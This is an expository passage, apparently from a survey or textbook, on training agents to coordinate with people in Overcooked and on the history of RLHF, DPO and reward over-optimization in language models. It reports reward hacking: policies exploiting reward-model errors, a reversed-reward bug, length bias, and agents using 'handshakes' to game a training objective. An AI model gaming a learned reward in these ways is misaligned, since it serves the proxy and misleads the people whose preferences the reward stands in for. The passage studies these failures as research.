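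In the competitive game, the human tries to keep the agent's score low. The agent goes right and expects 3 points, because a perfect opponent would then go left. If the human goes right by mistake, the agent gets 7. An opponent's mistake can only raise the agent's score, so the agent can safely prepare for perfect play.

In the cooperative game, both players get the same score, so an agent takes a risk if it expects perfect play from its partner. The agent goes left because that leads to the best outcome, worth 8 points, if the human plays correctly. She makes a mistake, and they both get 1, the worst outcome in the tree.

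Self-play also leads to arbitrary conventions. Suppose two chefs have to circle the same counter. It works equally well if both go clockwise or both go counterclockwise. Once two copies of an agent have settled on clockwise, they have no reason to practice going counterclockwise, and a person who prefers that direction will keep bumping into the agent. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, agents that trained together learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, a convention no person would guess.

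### The kitchens and the human models

To make a soup, the players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, transfer the soup to a dish and carry it to the serving counter. At each step, a player can move in one of four directions, stay still or interact with the square in front of them. Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens and recorded pairs of people playing in them. The table shows how many recorded games they kept.

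| Layout | Main difficulty | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The chefs easily collide | 16 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each chef is better placed for different jobs | 17 |
| Coordination Ring | The chefs have to circle a counter without blocking each other | 16 |
| Forced Coordination | Neither chef can make and serve a soup alone | 12 |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over the counter is faster than carrying them around | 15 |

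The players came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and each game lasted about 1,200 steps. The researchers dropped games that ended early or had very low scores. They used the rest for behavior cloning, which trains a network by supervised learning to predict a person's next action. If $h(a \mid s)$ is the probability the network gives to action $a$ in state $s$, training minimizes

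$$-\sum_t \log h(a_t \mid s_t)$$

over the recorded moves. To help the network generalize from so few games, the researchers described each state by 64 numbers they had chosen by hand, such as the relative position of the nearest onion. The resulting models sometimes got stuck walking into their partner, so the researchers added a rule that made them act at random after three steps in the same place.

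The researchers split the human games for each layout into two groups and trained a separate model on each. One model served as a training partner for agents. The other, called the "proxy human", stood in for a person during testing, so no agent could do well just by memorizing its training partner. The test was still easier than playing with a person, since the two models were probably more like each other than like any real player.

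### Results in simulation

Let $J(\pi, \sigma)$ be the average total score when an agent with policy $\pi$ plays with a partner whose policy is $\sigma$. Self-play looks for the policy that maximizes $J(\pi, \pi)$. Carroll and colleagues instead maximized $J(\pi, h)$ by treating the human model $h$ as part of the environment and running ordinary reinforcement learning. In most layouts, an agent that trained with a competent human model from the start left all the work to the model. So they began with self-play and gradually brought in the human model, except in Forced Coordination, where neither player can score alone.

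They compared this agent with several others:

- An agent trained by self-play.
- Agents from population-based training, in which three agents practiced with each other and altered copies of the best regularly replaced the worst.
- A planner that worked out the best joint plan for both chefs, took one step, and planned again after seeing what its partner did.
- A planner that used the human model to predict its partner.
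- The human model itself, playing as the agent.

The agents trained by self-play and population-based training scored very well when paired with themselves but much worse with the proxy human, where they struggled to match even an agent that simply imitated a person. The agent trained with the human model did much better with the proxy human and came closer to the "gold standard", an agent trained with the proxy human itself.

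Planning took so much computation that the researchers could test it in only two layouts. The joint planner also did badly with the proxy human, partly because it planned for a partner that moved perfectly and the proxy was much slower. A planner with an exact model of the proxy did far better. But when the planner used the other human model, the two players often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game. The planning tests had removed all randomness from the human models, so nothing broke the loop.

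### Results with people

Each of sixty people then played all five layouts with one of three agents: self-play, population-based training or the agent trained with the human model. The choice of agent significantly affected the score ($F(2,224) = 6.49$, $p < .01$, where $F$ compares the differences between groups with the variation within them). The agent trained with the human model scored higher than both self-play ($p = .01$) and population-based training ($p < .01$).

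It did better than both in three layouts and about as well as the better of them in the other two. Carroll and colleagues thought it did less well in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit because the human model was very poor there. In one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, training had gone badly and the agent left most of the hard work to its partner.

The advantage was smaller than in simulation, probably because people adapt. In Cramped Room, for example, the self-play agent kept to one route to the serving counter even when someone was in the way. People learned to move aside, which the proxy human could not learn to do. The agent trained with the human model was more flexible. In Coordination Ring, it tended to follow the person's choice of direction when carrying onions, though it kept to the shorter path when taking a plate to the pot.

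The result also depends on which games are included. Before the analysis, the researchers removed 41 games, many of them because the participant had mostly watched the agent or got in its way. When they put the uncooperative games back, the advantage over self-play just missed statistical significance ($p = .06$), although the advantage over population-based training remained. Real users will also test an agent's limits, so the evidence for an advantage over self-play is suggestive but not strong.

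### Human behavior or just variety?

Carroll and colleagues pointed out another possible explanation for their results. The human model behaves more randomly than a self-play agent, so training with it exposes an agent to more situations. The agent may have improved only because it had practiced recovering from unusual situations, in which case an equally random partner that didn't resemble a person would have worked as well.

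"On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination" argues that difficulty with unfamiliar situations is unlikely to explain why the self-play agents did badly. Population-based training is supposed to make agents more robust, but agents trained that way also did badly. The joint planner can cope with any situation because it replans after every step, yet it had the same trouble. The planner is reasonable evidence, though it was tested on only two layouts. The evidence from population-based training is weaker because the population had only three agents.

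In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) suggested that such a small population may have lost its diversity. At DeepMind, they trained 32 agents together and found that these did better than agents trained by self-play. With human partners, the agents trained together delivered about as many soups as an agent trained with a human model, but people liked the latter more.

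Strouse and colleagues had more success with a method they called Fictitious Co-Play:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random starting point, so that they can develop different conventions.
2. Save three versions of each agent: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained.
3. Freeze these 96 partners and train a new agent to get the highest average score with them.

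Because the partners never learn, the new agent has to adapt to them. It can't always go clockwise if some of its partners only go counterclockwise.

In a study with 114 people, teams with this agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with any other agent, including one trained with a human model. People also preferred it, although their preference over the human-model agent was only narrowly significant ($p = 0.047$). Without untrained and half-trained partners in training, the agent's average with a proxy human fell from 10.6 deliveries to 4.7. Real players often stand still, and an agent sees this constantly when it trains with untrained partners but rarely in self-play.

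So an agent can become a good partner in Overcooked without training on human data. That makes the rival explanation more plausible but doesn't prove it, because the 96 partners differed in skill and convention as well as in how randomly they acted. Neither study tested the explanation directly by comparing a human model with an equally erratic partner that imitated nobody. The human model used for comparison was also modest, trained on about 12,000 steps per layout where Carroll and colleagues had collected 18,000. And the method still used some human data, since the researchers relied on a proxy human, among other partners, to help choose which agents to test with people.

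### Partners with their own preferences

The 96 partners had all learned through self-play to score points. Strouse and colleagues acknowledged that their method might produce poor partners for people whose approach to a task doesn't match its reward function.

In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) built a kitchen where players can serve onion or tomato soup, but the tomatoes are far away. As a result, every agent in the Fictitious Co-Play population learned to make only onion soup. If a person starts a tomato soup, the agent trained with that population adds an onion and ruins it.

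To get more varied partners, Yu and colleagues gave each one a hidden reward function, with random weights on events such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup. During training, the partner maximized its hidden reward while the other player maximized the game's score. They removed partners that behaved alike and combined the rest with partners trained on the normal score. They then trained the final agent to score points with all of them.

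They proved that any fixed way of playing can result from some hidden reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann had used a similar fact to show that behavior can't reveal what someone wants, but it helps here because the method needs partners who act in many different ways, and their rewards don't have to match anybody's real preferences.

When a scripted partner did nothing but put tomatoes in pots, the new agent scored 278 and the best of three earlier methods scored 23. The researchers also recruited 60 volunteers and divided them among five layouts. In the kitchen with distant tomatoes, only the new agent ever correctly added a tomato to a pot that already contained some. It scored about as well as the other agents with people who made onion soup. However, the hidden rewards were only a way to create partners. The agent's own goal was still the game's score, whereas in the assistance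 games that other researchers built later, the agent tries to achieve the human's hidden goal.

Yu and colleagues also found that behavior-cloned human models covered only a small share of the ways people play. This may be one reason training with a single model had limited benefits, and it makes good scores with a proxy human less reassuring. Scores also depend heavily on how well researchers implement a method. Yu and colleagues' version of Fictitious Co-Play scored 283 with one of the 2019 human models in Asymmetric Advantages, twice the best published result.

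Other researchers have tried to make better use of human data. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (2022) aims to build human models that need less data, without relying on hand-chosen features. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a generative model on simulated partners and then adjusts it using a limited number of games with people.

### When are two conventions really different?

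Random starting points and random rewards don't guarantee useful variety. Two agents may take different routes to the same onion in ways that make no difference to a partner. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) proposed a stricter test, which counts two conventions as different only if a player following one scores badly with a player following the other.

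Their method adds conventions one at a time. Each new convention $\pi_n$ should do well with itself and badly with $\pi^*$, the earlier convention most compatible with it. But an agent can achieve this by cheating. It might put a plate in an odd place at the start of the game, check whether its partner picks the plate up, and stop cooperating if not. Sarkar and colleagues call this a handshake. To discourage it, they added "mixed-play", games that begin with moves from a mixture of both conventions and switch without warning to normal self-play. An agent that gives up after a failed handshake then loses points in the second part. The full loss is

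$$\mathcal{L}(\pi_n) = -J(\pi_n, \pi_n) + \alpha\, J(\pi_n, \pi^*) - \beta\, J_M(\pi_n, \pi^*),$$

where $J_M$ is the score from mixed-play and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights.

They trained an agent on eight such conventions and tested it with 25 people in Coordination Ring. The agent scored 3.68 on average, compared with 2.08 for self-play, 2.48 for the version without mixed-play, and 3.25 for an expert human partner. Of the 25 people, 20 mostly followed the first convention, which was the one plain self-play had found. But nobody followed a single convention throughout, so an agent trained only on that convention would still have met unfamiliar behavior. The study didn't include an agent trained with a human model, so it doesn't show whether human data would have helped further.

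### Training in many kitchens

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues had suggested another way to test their rival explanation, which was to train a single agent on arbitrary layouts. Even in self-play, the variety of layouts might force the agent to learn general ways of coordinating that also work with people.

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, carried out an experiment very close to this. Their program can generate about $10^{17}$ solvable kitchens. For a kitchen $m$, write $J(\pi, \sigma; m)$ for the average score there. They trained an agent to maximize

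$$\mathbb{E}_{m}\big[J(\pi, \pi; m)\big],$$

which is ordinary self-play in a constantly changing kitchen. They kept the five original layouts out of training.

Eighty people then played in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The agent scored significantly higher with them than a Fictitious Co-Play agent that had trained in the kitchen used for the test. It also collided with people less often than the other agents, and people rated it the least frustrating and the best at adapting to them. This is good evidence that self-play can produce an agent that works well with people if the training situations are varied enough.

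Jha and colleagues' agent still scored lower than E3T, an earlier method they included for comparison. They suggest that their agent may have lost points by giving way to people playing badly. E3T also uses self-play, but adds randomness to one player's actions and trains a network to predict what other players will do. Of these methods, it is the closest to the idea that a noisy partner is enough, but because it also uses prediction, its success doesn't show how much the noise contributes. On 100 new layouts, the E3T and Fictitious Co-Play agents, each trained in a single kitchen, scored nothing.

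Training in varied kitchens doesn't always prevent rigid conventions. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, tested agents in a small game where two players must meet at one of two goals. With an unfamiliar partner and new goal locations, Jha and colleagues' method scored about half as much as a method that varied both partners and environments. This combined method trains a population of self-play agents and then trains a new agent with them, with both stages spanning many environments. The new agent also learns to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate its partner. Without this prediction task, agents from separate training runs cooperated less well.

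Zhang and colleagues had 73 people play Overcooked with six agents in the same two layouts. Their agent scored highest and people rated it the most adaptable, even though it had never trained in either layout. The six agents did not include E3T or an agent trained with a human model. The results strongly support varied training, but they don't settle whether adding good human data would improve it.

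### Language models in the kitchen

Researchers have also used Overcooked to test language models. *VS-Bench* (2025) includes it in a set of games for vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. *DuoCook* (Jiao, Regmi and colleagues, 2026) tested five such models on 20 maps in a similar cooking game. The best completed 35% of the orders. In each game, the same model controlled both players, deciding for each separately, so the test measured planning and division of labor but not whether the model could adapt to an unfamiliar partner.

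Partner modeling is more explicit in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026). One of the paper's agents plays a burrito version of the game. In the agent's written instructions, the model is told that its teammate cannot communicate and that it should infer the teammate's intentions from their position, what they are holding and which stations are nearby.

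Carroll and colleagues studied the same problem but addressed it differently. The burrito agent gets its advice about partners from a prompt, and the two vision-language benchmarks use the game to measure what existing models can do. Testing a language model in Overcooked is therefore not evidence that its developers used the training method from the 2019 experiment.

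## 2019–2022: Reward models move to language models

A summary or a piece of advice doesn't come with a score, as a game of Overcooked does, and often the only way to find out whether it is good is to ask people. That makes text a natural use for the comparison method that Christiano and colleagues had tested on Atari games. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI tried the method on a language model, a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text.

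Such a network is already a policy, in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. It produces an answer by choosing one token after another. The network learns to write fluently before anyone gives it feedback, during a stage called pretraining, when its developers train it to predict a large collection of existing text.

### From clips to whole answers

Ziegler and colleagues used a version of the language model GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In two of their four tasks, the model had to continue a passage from a book, either happily or with vivid physical descriptions. Labelers saw four continuations and picked the best. If $r(x, y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the predicted probability that they pick answer $y_b$ is

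$$\frac{e^{r(x, y_b)}}{\sum_i e^{r(x, y_i)}},$$

which is the Atari preference formula with four options instead of two. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO then trained the language model to write continuations with higher scores.

About 5,000 comparisons, roughly as many as people had given for one Atari game, were enough to train the model. Labelers preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description.

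The table compares the 2017 procedure with the one that researchers developed for text between 2019 and 2022.

| | Atari | Text |
|---|---|---|
| What people compare | Clips one or two seconds long | Whole answers to the same prompt |
| Loss | Exponential comparison formula | The same formula |
| Reward model | Separate network that scores each step | Separate network that scores the whole answer |
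| Environment | A game that reacts to each move | A prompt |
| Starting policy | Random play | A pretrained language model |
| Penalty for leaving the starting policy | None | Yes |
| New comparisons | Throughout training | Usually in batches between training runs |

Moving from games to language made the reinforcement learning problem much simpler. A bad move in a game can matter minutes later, but a language model gets one score for each answer, and the answer doesn't affect the next prompt. Pretraining also removed most of the exploration problem that Ibarz and colleagues had addressed with demonstrations, since a pretrained model produces some decent answers from the start.

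### Staying close to the starting model

A language model can lose its fluency during reward training, whereas an Atari agent that starts with random play has no existing skill to lose. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model purely to maximize a score for positive sentiment, it continued a romantic passage with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The scoring network had learned from ordinary prose, so its scores for such text were meaningless.

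To prevent this, they subtracted a penalty from the reward:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the starting model, $\pi$ is the policy in training, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty (not the rationality parameter from earlier sections). The policy loses reward for an answer it gives more often than the starting model did. The logarithm's average over the policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Ziegler and colleagues took the idea from work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had used it to generate music and dialogue.

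The policy that maximizes the penalized reward has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose a model has three possible answers to a question. A dull answer has a reward of 0, a helpful one has a reward of 1, and the third is nonsense that the reward model mistakenly scores at 3. The table shows how often the best policy gives each answer.

| | Dull | Helpful | Nonsense |
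|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90% | 10% | 0.0001% |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 55% | 45% | 0.02% |
| $\beta = 0.25$ | 14% | 84% | 2.5% |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | Almost never | 0.02% | 99.98% |

With $\beta = 0.5$, the helpful answer has a penalized reward of $1 - 0.5 \ln(45/10)$, or about 0.25. The dull answer has a penalized reward of $0 - 0.5 \ln(55/90)$, also about 0.25, so the policy gains nothing by shifting probability from one to the other. Weakening the penalty makes the model more helpful up to a point, but if the penalty is too weak, the policy learns to give answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

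The penalty protects only against errors that the starting model rarely makes. A bug in Ziegler and colleagues' code once reversed the reward while still keeping the model close to natural language. Because the instructions told labelers to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, the model learned to write only readable, sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished.

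### Summaries and the people who judge them

For their other two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and news articles, Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 comparisons each. Labelers preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. But the model had mostly learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% for news. The first three sentences of the source text did even better with labelers.

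Copying made the summaries more accurate. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found that 26 and 29 contained only statements that the source supported, compared with 11 and 20 for a model that paraphrased more. They had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying. That doesn't explain why labelers preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people, and the researchers suspected that some were using copying as a quick check for accuracy. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time on the best of four summaries, but agreed with the labelers less than half the time. The reward model learned from the labelers' choices even where these differed from what the researchers wanted, as had happened when Atari annotators rewarded hitting the ball.

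Researchers had collected comparisons during training, so a careless labeler's judgments could reach the reward model before anyone noticed. Ziegler and colleagues recommended working in batches instead. Researchers would collect comparisons, train a reward model, freeze it while training the policy, and then collect comparisons of the new policy's answers.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues followed this plan at OpenAI. They gave labelers detailed instructions, answered questions in a chat room and monitored how often labelers agreed with them. Labelers came to agree with the researchers on 77% of choices between two summaries, while the researchers agreed with each other on 73%.

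"Learning to summarize from human feedback" (2020) trained a reward model on 64,832 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, then used it to train language models. People preferred summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries. The models trained with human feedback also summarized news articles well, although the feedback had covered only Reddit posts. Optimizing ROUGE, a standard measure of a summary's overlap with a human-written one, gave much worse results than optimizing the reward model.

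Given these numbers, the Atari shortcut of automatically ranking an expert's clip above the agent's wouldn't have worked here. Stiennon and colleagues included the human-written summaries in their comparisons but let labelers decide which summary was better, and labelers often chose the model's.

Freezing the reward model had caused agents' performance to collapse in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge. With text, the penalty limits how far the policy can move before the next batch of comparisons, but it doesn't remove the problem. When Stiennon and colleagues weakened the penalty on an earlier reward model, people's ratings rose and then fell while the predicted ratings kept rising. Later researchers studied this effect as over-optimization. The reward model also tended to score longer summaries higher. When labelers had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the improved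 version higher 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. Length explained part of the policy's advantage, but with length held equal, people still preferred the summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter version about 65% of the time.

Labelers spent thousands of hours on the comparisons, and training the larger policy took the equivalent of one graphics processor running for 320 days.

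### Following instructions

Summarization is a single task with fairly clear standards. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to whatever customers typed into OpenAI's GPT-3, from brainstorming to rewriting. By then, researchers called it reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. They produced the InstructGPT models in three steps:

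1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned from the rankings.
3. PPO trained the model from the first step to maximize the reward, using another 31,000 prompts.

Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the second step produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. Comparisons from the same ranking overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data, so they kept each prompt's comparisons together.

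Training on feedback also made the model worse at some standard tests, such as answering questions about a passage and translating French. To counter this, Ouyang and colleagues mixed in more of the original text prediction and maximized

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(z)\big].$$

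The policy now has to stay close to $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$, the model from the first step, and $\gamma$ sets how much the policy continues to train on predicting pretraining text $z$. This training greatly reduced the drops in test scores without making labelers like the answers less.

Labelers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3's answers 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. They preferred even the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, the rate of made-up information was 41% for GPT-3 and 21% for InstructGPT.

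The models still invented facts, gave long, evasive answers to simple questions and accepted false premises. They showed no significant improvement on tests of social bias. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledged that the contractors were judging answers to other people's questions. In an assistance game, the human who gives the evidence knows what she wants, but a contractor has to guess from a few lines of text what a customer wanted, and the reward model then learns that guess.

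### GopherCite and Sparrow

DeepMind's researchers used the method to address whether answers are true, which raters can't determine just by reading them carefully. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model, to support each answer with an exact quote from a web page. The quote is meant to make the answer easier to check, like the explanations that Leike and colleagues had suggested a user could ask for.

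GopherCite's reward model learned from 33,242 rated pairs. Raters found the system's answers both plausible and supported by the quote for 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set that asked for explanations. The 80% result did not use reinforcement learning. A model trained on highly rated examples wrote 64 answers to each question, and the system returned the one with the highest reward. When the system used the reward scores to decide which questions to decline, answering "I don't know" to the lowest-scoring third, the figures rose to 90% and 80% of the questions it still answered.

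GopherCite's main failure was that it could support a false answer with a quote. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. On a test built around common misconceptions, raters called 59% of one version's answers plausible and supported, but only 22% were truthful and informative. The raters' comments suggest that they knew such claims were untrue and were applying the definition of "supported" they had been given. Requiring a quote made the problem worse, since hardly any web page states that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings.

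Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, built Sparrow, a 70-billion-parameter model that answers questions in conversation and can search the web. They trained its preference reward models on 73,273 comparisons of answers, including 23,412 from GopherCite. They also wrote 23 rules, such as not giving financial advice, and asked people to try to make Sparrow break a particular one. A second kind of reward model was trained on these conversations to estimate whether Sparrow had broken a given rule. It checks a text against a written instruction, as Bahdanau and colleagues' reward model did with arrangements of blocks.

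The rules were necessary because training on preferences alone made the model more popular but also more likely to break them. With both kinds of reward, Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of conversations where people tried to make it. When it gave evidence for a factual answer, raters found the answer plausible and supported by the evidence 78% of the time.

Reinforcement learning also made Sparrow more biased. On a test with ambiguous questions about people from different groups, its average bias score rose from 0.05 to 0.10, where 0 is balanced and 1 means always choosing the stereotype. Much of the increase seems to have come from Sparrow answering "I don't know" less often. A rater who sees one conversation can't easily spot this bias, because each answer may be acceptable even though the average is skewed. More comparisons of the same kind probably wouldn't have corrected the bias.

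### The line of descent and its rivals

The language model papers share authors with the Atari work and cite it. Christiano was an author of the 2017 paper and of all three OpenAI papers on text. Leike, who wrote DeepMind's agenda, later led a team on InstructGPT at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving worked on the Atari experiments with demonstrations, then on OpenAI's first text experiments, and later on GopherCite and Sparrow. Menick and colleagues write that they follow the 2017 pipeline with a few small differences, and Ouyang and colleagues write that RLHF was originally developed for simulated robots and Atari games.

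The 2017 paper was one of several sources. Menick and colleagues note that researchers had been developing reinforcement learning from preferences for over a decade. Stiennon and colleagues trace their reward modeling to "learning to rank", which search engines use to order results, sometimes based on what people click. Others had already used human feedback as a reward for translation and dialogue systems. In 2019, at the same time as Ziegler and colleagues, Florian Böhm and colleagues learned a reward function from ratings of 2,500 news summaries and used it to train a summarizer.

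The procedure used to train InstructGPT, GopherCite and Sparrow came from the 2017 paper and kept its loss and its separate reward model. But someone would probably have trained language models on learned rewards even without the Atari experiments.

None of these systems used inverse reinforcement learning. The systems that had demonstrations learned to imitate them. InstructGPT's contractors wrote answers for the model to copy, while Menick and colleagues had a language model generate the examples and kept the ones people rated highly. None of the researchers tried to infer a reward function that would explain why a person had written a particular answer, though others later took up that problem for text. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Shah did not co-write any of the five papers. Stiennon and colleagues cite Jeon, Milli and Dragan's work on combining many kinds of feedback, but only as a direction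 for future work.

### Training without a separate reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) removed one of the two parts that text training had kept from Atari. Its method, usually called DPO, starts from the formula for the best policy under the penalty. Solving that formula for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. It is hard to calculate because it sums over every possible answer. But people compare answers to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ adds the same amount to both rewards and disappears from the difference. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, one can therefore put this expression into the comparison formula and train the policy directly. If a labeler preferred answer $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss is

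$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\rho(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\rho(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

In the earlier example of the dull and helpful answers, let's say $\beta = 0.5$ and a labeler prefers the helpful one. At the start, the policy is identical to the starting model, so both logarithms are zero, the predicted preference is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If training moves the policy from 90% dull and 10% helpful to 55% and 45%, the difference in the brackets becomes 1, the predicted preference rises to 73% and the loss falls to 0.31. A separate reward model that scored the helpful answer 1 point higher would make the same prediction, and training on it with the same penalty would lead to the same policy.

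DPO keeps the comparison likelihood and the penalty but needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports results similar to or better than those of existing RLHF methods, with almost no tuning. It leaves open whether the resulting policy performs as well on unfamiliar prompts as one trained on an explicit reward model, and how over-optimization appears without such a model.

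DPO in its basic form is less flexible than a separate reward model because it learns only from answers that people have already compared. GopherCite used its reward model to choose among 64 answers and to decide when not to answer, and InstructGPT's could score answers to 31,000 prompts that contractors had not ranked answers for. If all the answers DPO learns from came from an early version of the model, they may be of little use in correcting a later version's mistakes, as with the early feedback in Pong.

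DPO didn't make reward models obsolete. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) presents DPO as an alternative to RLHF and notes that a poorly trained reward model can badly damage the policy.

Reward models are also unnecessary when a program can check the answer, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or by running code against tests. Developers now train language models on such checks. These experiments already combined automatic checks with learned rewards. Ziegler and colleagues gave a fixed reward of −1 to any continuation that didn't end a sentence in the right place, and Sparrow's reward included automatic checks for validity and conciseness alongside the learned scores. Such checks are inexpensive and consistent, but they can't determine whether advice is considerate or a summary covers what matters. Developers still need people's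 judgments of those qualities, whether they use them to train a reward model or to train the language model directly with DPO.

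## 2021–2026: Reward hacking and assisted evaluation in language models

When DeepMind published its 2018 agenda, nobody knew how far an agent could optimize a learned reward before the results got worse, and nobody had shown that trained assistants could help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. Researchers could test both once they began applying reward modeling to text.

### When more optimization makes answers worse

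Stiennon and colleagues had already seen people's ratings of summaries rise and then fall as the researchers weakened the penalty on their language model. Measuring such a curve is expensive because each point needs many new human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they called the "gold" model and whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. Finally, they optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

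They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-$n$ sampling, leaves the language model unchanged, generates $n$ answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gains in gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

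where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method. Roughly, $\alpha$ gives the initial benefit of optimizing and $\beta$ gives the damage from doing too much of it.

If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks with a gain of 1 at $d = 2$, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. Choosing from 22,000 answers raises $d$ to 3 and lowers the gain to 0.75, although the proxy score of the chosen answer rises.

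Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it with up to 60,000. It still fit, which is stronger evidence for the formula than its fit to the data they had used to choose it.

Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the labels barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization because its answers started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. At any given distance, the gold score was no higher with the KL penalty than without it, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings, and the penalty did help in Coste and colleagues' ensemble experiments.

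The same thing had happened to some of the Atari agents trained on frozen reward models. The language experiment adds a measurement of how far a policy can be optimized against such a model before the true score falls, and how that changes with the reward model's size.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed and equally spread out, the gold score would rise half as fast as the proxy's score but never drop.

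New comparisons should help with this, as they did in Atari. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of covering the same total distance in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each. Every stage gains $(d/k)(\alpha - \beta \log (d/k))$, so the total is

$$d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k).$$

Four stages instead of one would add about $1.4\,\beta d$ to the gold score. This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from stage to stage and that the distances can be summed, but the paper did not test either assumption.

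*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality with DPO and similar methods. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well when GPT-4 judged quality. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. *Direct Preference Optimization* had left open whether removing the reward model would prevent the problem, and these results show that it does not.

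### How much more feedback buys

The 2022 experiment gave no clean formula for the effect of collecting more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the policy may use up, the gain in true reward grows roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}.$$

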